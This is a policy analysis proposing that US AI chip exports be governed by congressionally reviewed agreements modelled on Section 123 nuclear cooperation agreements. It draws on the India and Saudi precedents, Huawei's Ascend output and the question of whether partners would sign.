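| Criterion | For chips | Nearest workable term | Protection lost | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting safeguards | Carries over in part | Duties for the life of each chip, and a fixed term for listed models | Control over copies and descendants of models | Ansari, on copying |
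| 2. Safeguards on all activities | No counterpart | National register of large data centers | Knowledge of what other suppliers' chips are doing | Al Ramiah and colleagues, on a registry |
| 3. No military use | No counterpart | List of banned uses, and a limit on military customers | Any harmful use missing from the list | Hatz, on general-purpose technology |
| 4. Right of return | Carries over | Return or partial remedies after a clear breach | Most of the chips' value, if return is slow | None |
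| 5. Consent to retransfer | Carries over | Consent to move chips, with a limit on remote access | Rentals through front companies | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, on re-exports |
| 6. Physical security | Carries over | Published standard that rises with the size of the site | Protection against theft by the host government | Ansari, on hardware that reveals tampering |
| 7. Consent to enrichment or reprocessing | Carries over in part | Consent to the largest training runs | Control over fine-tuning, distillation and small runs | Belfield, on advance approval |
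| 8. Approved storage | No counterpart | Minimum security level for each class of model | Assurance that no other copy exists | Belfield, on security levels |
| 9. Facilities built with sensitive technology | No counterpart | Licences for listed items, and the same terms for joint projects | Control over sites that others build with what they learned | *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, on the spread of methods |

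## Whether partners would sign and the criteria would hold

A statutory chip agreement assumes that partner governments need American chips enough to accept public, binding terms, and that those terms will hold when a president wants an exception. The first assumption looks fairly safe for the largest buyers until about 2030. Experience with nuclear agreements is less reassuring about the second. The president had to get a law through Congress to exempt India from one of the nine criteria for those agreements, but the United States dropped other long-standing demands, which were not among the nine, after a report to Congress or with no formal step at all.

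### What Huawei can supply

A government that rejects American terms would probably turn to Huawei's Ascend chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. The most powerful of them, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output therefore has less than 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million chips but still put the share at about 4 percent, and expected it to fall to 2 percent in 2027.

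| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 5.9 million | 23 million |
| Abu Dhabi campus at full size | 1.75 million Blackwell | 4.4 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| G42's licence of November 2025 | 35,000 Blackwell | 87,500 |
| Huawei's 2026 bid in Egypt | 2,008 Ascend | About 1,000 |

Huawei's AI chip output for 2026 would fill only a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus. To replace the chips in G42's first licence, Huawei would have to send about 150,000 of its own, a tenth of the year's production, while Chinese developers are short of chips. Its production is limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI thinks its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

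Price makes the comparison less one-sided. At assumed prices of $20,000 for the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar. But the two may be level on memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more for answering users' questions. A government that wants to run existing models rather than train its own could reasonably choose Huawei, if Huawei had the chips to sell.

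Egypt nearly tested this in August 2026. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that Huawei bid to build the government's AI data centers within twelve months, using 1,408 Ascend 950s for training and another 600 chips for running models. The deal would have been the first known export of Huawei's best chips. The State Department immediately began assembling a counteroffer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping then visited Cairo and agreed with President Sisi to "expand cooperation" on AI.

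Huawei's bid in Egypt was equivalent to about 400 Blackwell chips. A law that required agreements for projects above 100,000 chips would not have applied, so American companies could have competed under ordinary licences. Huawei can win business of this size, but it cannot yet supply projects large enough for Congress to want an agreement. Still, larger buyers will have noticed that a small Chinese bid got Egypt a prompt American offer.

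### The argument for selling widely

People who favour wide exports argue that American delays and conditions drive buyers to China. David Sacks made this case in May 2025, the day after a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, gave a speech presenting a national AI system running on Huawei chips. Sacks shared reports of the speech as a reason to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. TrendForce (2025) reported that the companies behind the system planned to install 3,000 processors by 2026. Teo's office later retracted the remarks about Huawei, and Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

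So that episode is poor evidence of buyers switching, though Huawei has since become more active abroad. Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, reports plans for a first South Korean launch in late 2026, and Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, describes similar interest in Latin America. On 30 November, Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A cloud service lets Huawei earn money abroad without giving up scarce chips, but it would not satisfy a government that wants the hardware in its own country.

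The argument may get stronger with time. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei plans to begin stacking layers of circuits in its Ascend chips that year, which could partly make up for its older manufacturing equipment. A partner that signed a five-year agreement in 2027 would be negotiating the next one in 2032, when Huawei might offer a better alternative. Washington therefore has a reason to conclude the first agreements soon, while it can still get good terms.

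### Sovereignty and sudden cutoffs

Some governments may object more to depending on Washington than to the terms themselves. Teo praised the Malaysian system because the country would no longer need overseas clouds or data centers, and called this AI sovereignty. Publishing an agreement could strengthen the objection, because ministers would have to defend American inspections to their parliaments and newspapers. Saudi Arabia resisted the IAEA's Additional Protocol for years and eventually accepted extra inspections only at joint sites.

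However, licences leave a buyer more exposed to changes in US policy. The rules for shipping chips to Malaysia changed twice between May 2025 and November 2026. A company that plans a data center over three years and runs it for another five cannot rely on rules that change this often. The UAE's nuclear agreement with the United States, by contrast, has been in force since December 2009, through three changes of president.

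But an agreement doesn't guarantee supply either. Saudi Arabia's energy minister signed the nuclear agreement on 22 July 2026. The next day President Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition, but AGSI reports that White House officials insist cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins. They can insist on this because a nuclear agreement permits exports without obliging the United States to license any.

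It would be hard to persuade buyers to sign a chip agreement that offered them no more than this. The law could create a presumption that the Commerce Department will approve licences within the agreed quantities, and could require written notice and a chance to correct a breach before supplies stop. Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act already lists events that oblige the United States to end nuclear exports, including a material violation of the nuclear agreement. For chips, Congress could go further and allow the United States to stop supplies only for listed events or in an emergency. The partner would then know which actions put its supply at risk, but the Commerce Department would lose some of the discretion that makes licences useful.

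Gulf buyers would probably sign on those terms, though they would bargain hard, because only American suppliers can provide enough chips for their plans. G42 has bought chips without a licence since July 2026, so a law would have to end or phase out its approval to do so before the UAE had much reason to negotiate.

Countries such as Germany may be harder to persuade, even though they are closer US allies. A German data center with no Chinese owner or large Chinese customer needs no chip licence today, so an agreement would only add obligations. The United States could offer protection against future licence requirements, which might appeal to allies after the changes of 2025 and 2026. If it offered nothing, American chipmakers would justifiably lobby against the law on the allies' behalf.

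### India: a criterion that Congress set aside

India has nuclear weapons, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and does not allow inspections of all its nuclear activities. The law does not count India as a nuclear-weapon state, so criterion 2 applies to it. The Bush administration wanted an agreement even though India could not meet that criterion.

Congress itself made the exception in the Hyde Act of 2006, which exempted cooperation with India from some of the requirements. A second act approved the finished agreement in October 2008. Congress also kept a say afterwards, according to Kerr and Nikitin. In 2010, the two governments negotiated procedures for two Indian plants that would reprocess American fuel, including American checks on physical security. Congress had 30 days to block the arrangement by joint resolution and did not. Any further plant for that fuel would need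 a new arrangement, which would also go to Congress.

A president can get Congress to set aside a statutory criterion for a country that enough members favor, as happened with India, but it takes a lot of work. India's exception required two laws in two years, with recorded votes. The criterion still applied to other countries, and the later agreements with the UAE, Vietnam, Mexico and the Philippines all had to meet it.

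The Bush administration had argued that an agreement with this exception would bring reactor sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The agreement still runs until 2048. Members of Congress asked to waive a chip criterion in return for promised investment should want the investment to come first, or the waiver to expire if it doesn't arrive.

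### Saudi Arabia: demands that were not among the nine

According to the State Department's assessment, the Saudi agreement meets all nine criteria, so it did not need an exemption. The administration dropped two demands that went beyond those criteria: that Saudi Arabia adopt the Additional Protocol, and that it give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel.

Congress had tried to turn the first demand into law. Marco Rubio, as a senator, wrote a bill with Ed Markey that would have required both terms of any Saudi agreement, but it did not pass. Section 1264 of the defence act for 2020, which did pass, bars the president from sending Congress the assessment a new agreement needs for ordinary review if the partner has no Additional Protocol in force. But the bar ends 90 days after the president sends four committees a report on how the agreement would advance American security and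 not contribute to proliferation.

The administration sent that report around 24 November 2025, nine months before it submitted the agreement. Davenport (2026) obtained a copy for *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. In the report, the administration argues that an American role would keep competitors from exploiting the opening "for decades to come" and would help restore American leadership in the nuclear market, but it does not explain how the substitute inspections compare with the Additional Protocol. Ending the bar did not require a vote in Congress. Rubio, by then Secretary of State, co-signed the memorandum to the president on the agreement.

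Because Congress had not made the Additional Protocol a tenth criterion, the administration had only to write a report and wait in order to leave it out of the Saudi agreement. If it had been a criterion, leaving it out would have required an exemption and a vote of approval in both chambers. The administration might well have lost that vote, since the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and its senior Democrat had both said that a Saudi agreement should meet the stricter standard.

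An administration can also meet a criterion and still allow what most members of Congress wanted to prevent. The Saudi text satisfies criterion 7 because enrichment needs US consent, but Washington can give that consent after the joint study. A chip clause that required US consent to the largest training runs would have the same weakness. If Congress wants to forbid something, such as the use of American chips for Chinese military work, it has to write a prohibition, because the president decides how strictly to use a right of consent.

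South Korea's agreement left a similar decision for later by allowing uranium enrichment to below 20 percent if a joint commission agrees. American administrations long opposed using that option, but Trump reversed the policy in November 2025, and the two countries are now negotiating the details.

| American demand | Where it was written | What it took to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities | Section 123 | Two acts of Congress, for India |
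| Additional Protocol | Defence act for 2020 | A report and 90 days, for Saudi Arabia |
| No enrichment by South Korea | US policy, under an agreement that allowed it with consent | A decision by the president |
| No enrichment by Saudi Arabia | US policy | A decision by the president, then the ordinary review |

Concessions to one partner also spread to others. The UAE accepted both of the stricter terms in 2009, but its agreement lets it seek a revision if the United States gives a neighbour better ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026; Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Chip buyers would ask for the same clause. Fixed criteria would limit the damage, because a partner could use the clause only to win back what it had conceded beyond the minimum those criteria set.

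Washington may show more resolve over chips than it did over reactors, because it faces less competition. Saudi Arabia had invited reactor bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and the United States is weak in that market. The fear that another seller would step in was at least plausible, although the Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has ever supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. In chips, the other seller's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, so an administration that gave up inspections of a large data center would find it much harder to blame the competition.

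### The Saudi agreement in Congress

House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval against Trump's nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia in September 2026 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Senators Merkley and Markey introduced their own on 15 October. On 1 December they expected a Senate vote within days, and The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13* gives the latest expected date. Zengerle reports that the resolution is unlikely to win majorities in both chambers, and Trump could veto it if it did. The think tank FDD (2026), which wants Congress to oppose the agreement, called an override "a remote prospect". The agreement should therefore enter into force this month.

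Section 123 tells the committees to hold hearings, but Congress had held no public ones on the Saudi agreement by 30 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Two side letters also remain classified. Press reports suggest that they cover the preference for American suppliers, and perhaps a provision that would let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment without the United States after ten years. Members of Congress can read the letters, but the public cannot judge the agreement without them. A chip law modelled on Section 123 should treat any side letter that changes a partner's duties as part of the agreement and require that it be published with the rest.

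Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the Congress that meets in January will be less friendly to the agreement. It could attach conditions to nuclear exports, as Congress did for China in 1985, or use hearings and budgets to slow them. A law with new conditions would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote to override his veto. Saudi Arabia therefore has an agreement in force but an uncertain supply of reactors, which weakens the claim that review by Congress gives the buyer certainty.

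### How long agreements take

The median gap between signature and entry into force is about seven and a half months across the 26 agreements for which Kerr and Nikitin give both dates. Singapore's agreement took less than four and a half months in 2024, while Mexico's took four and a half years and Turkey's nearly eight years. These figures exclude negotiations, which in the Saudi case lasted more than a decade, long enough that two generations of chips could wear out.

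Most of the Saudi delay came from the dispute over inspections and enrichment. Once Washington had dropped its demands, the two governments went from a public framework in November 2025 to a signed text in July 2026. No procedure would have made Saudi Arabia accept the Additional Protocol sooner. If the law fixes a term that a partner rejects, the talks will continue until one side concedes, and a buyer that needs chips quickly may well concede first. Better procedures can save time only on drafting, approval and updates.

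Updates matter because chips change quickly. Huawei plans a new Ascend chip for each year from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia is selling Blackwell Ultra and Rubin chips in 2026 and should follow with Feynman in 2028. It claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. At that rate, if an agreement limited the state company in the earlier example to its present 100 megawatts, the company could still go from 87,500 H100-equivalents to about 470,000 by replacing its 35,000 Blackwell chips with Rubin ones.

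**A model text.** Congress could attach a standard agreement to the law with the required clauses already drafted, leaving negotiators to settle only the sites, the quantities and the partner's own legal procedures. The IAEA has used this method successfully. It published a model Additional Protocol in 1997, and 144 states have since ratified their own protocols. India negotiated a version that critics consider weak, which shows the risk of allowing changes. Agreements that used the model text unchanged could get a shorter review, and the State Department could mark every change in the others.

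**A fast track for close allies.** One nuclear agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, covers 27 countries. A similar chip agreement with the European Union would avoid about two dozen separate negotiations, though member states may not want Brussels to bargain over their data centers. The Energy Department also keeps a list of countries to which companies can send certain nuclear know-how without specific permission, based mainly on which countries have nuclear agreements. A chip law could similarly give listed allies a 30-day review and lighter reporting. It should still hold them to the criteria, because otherwise every buyer would negotiate to get on the list. Congress should name the countries in the law.

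Nuclear agreements leave some matters to subsequent arrangements, many of which can take effect 15 days after the Energy Department publishes them. More sensitive arrangements, such as consent to reprocess spent fuel, also require a report to Congress. Chip agreements could similarly put performance thresholds, the current security standard and the method of checking a chip's location in an annex, with a faster and a slower procedure for changing it. A better location check could be adopted in 15 days, while doubling the number of chips a partner may hold should take longer, and Congress should be able to block it.

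An administration could also hide a concession in an annex. A report that few people outside Congress saw was enough to set aside the 2020 restriction on nuclear agreements, and a technical annex would attract even less attention. The law should therefore require the Commerce Department to publish each change with the old text beside the new, and should state that no annex can suspend a criterion. A president who wanted to drop inspections for one partner would then have to ask Congress for an exemption, even if the change was one line in a table of technical limits.
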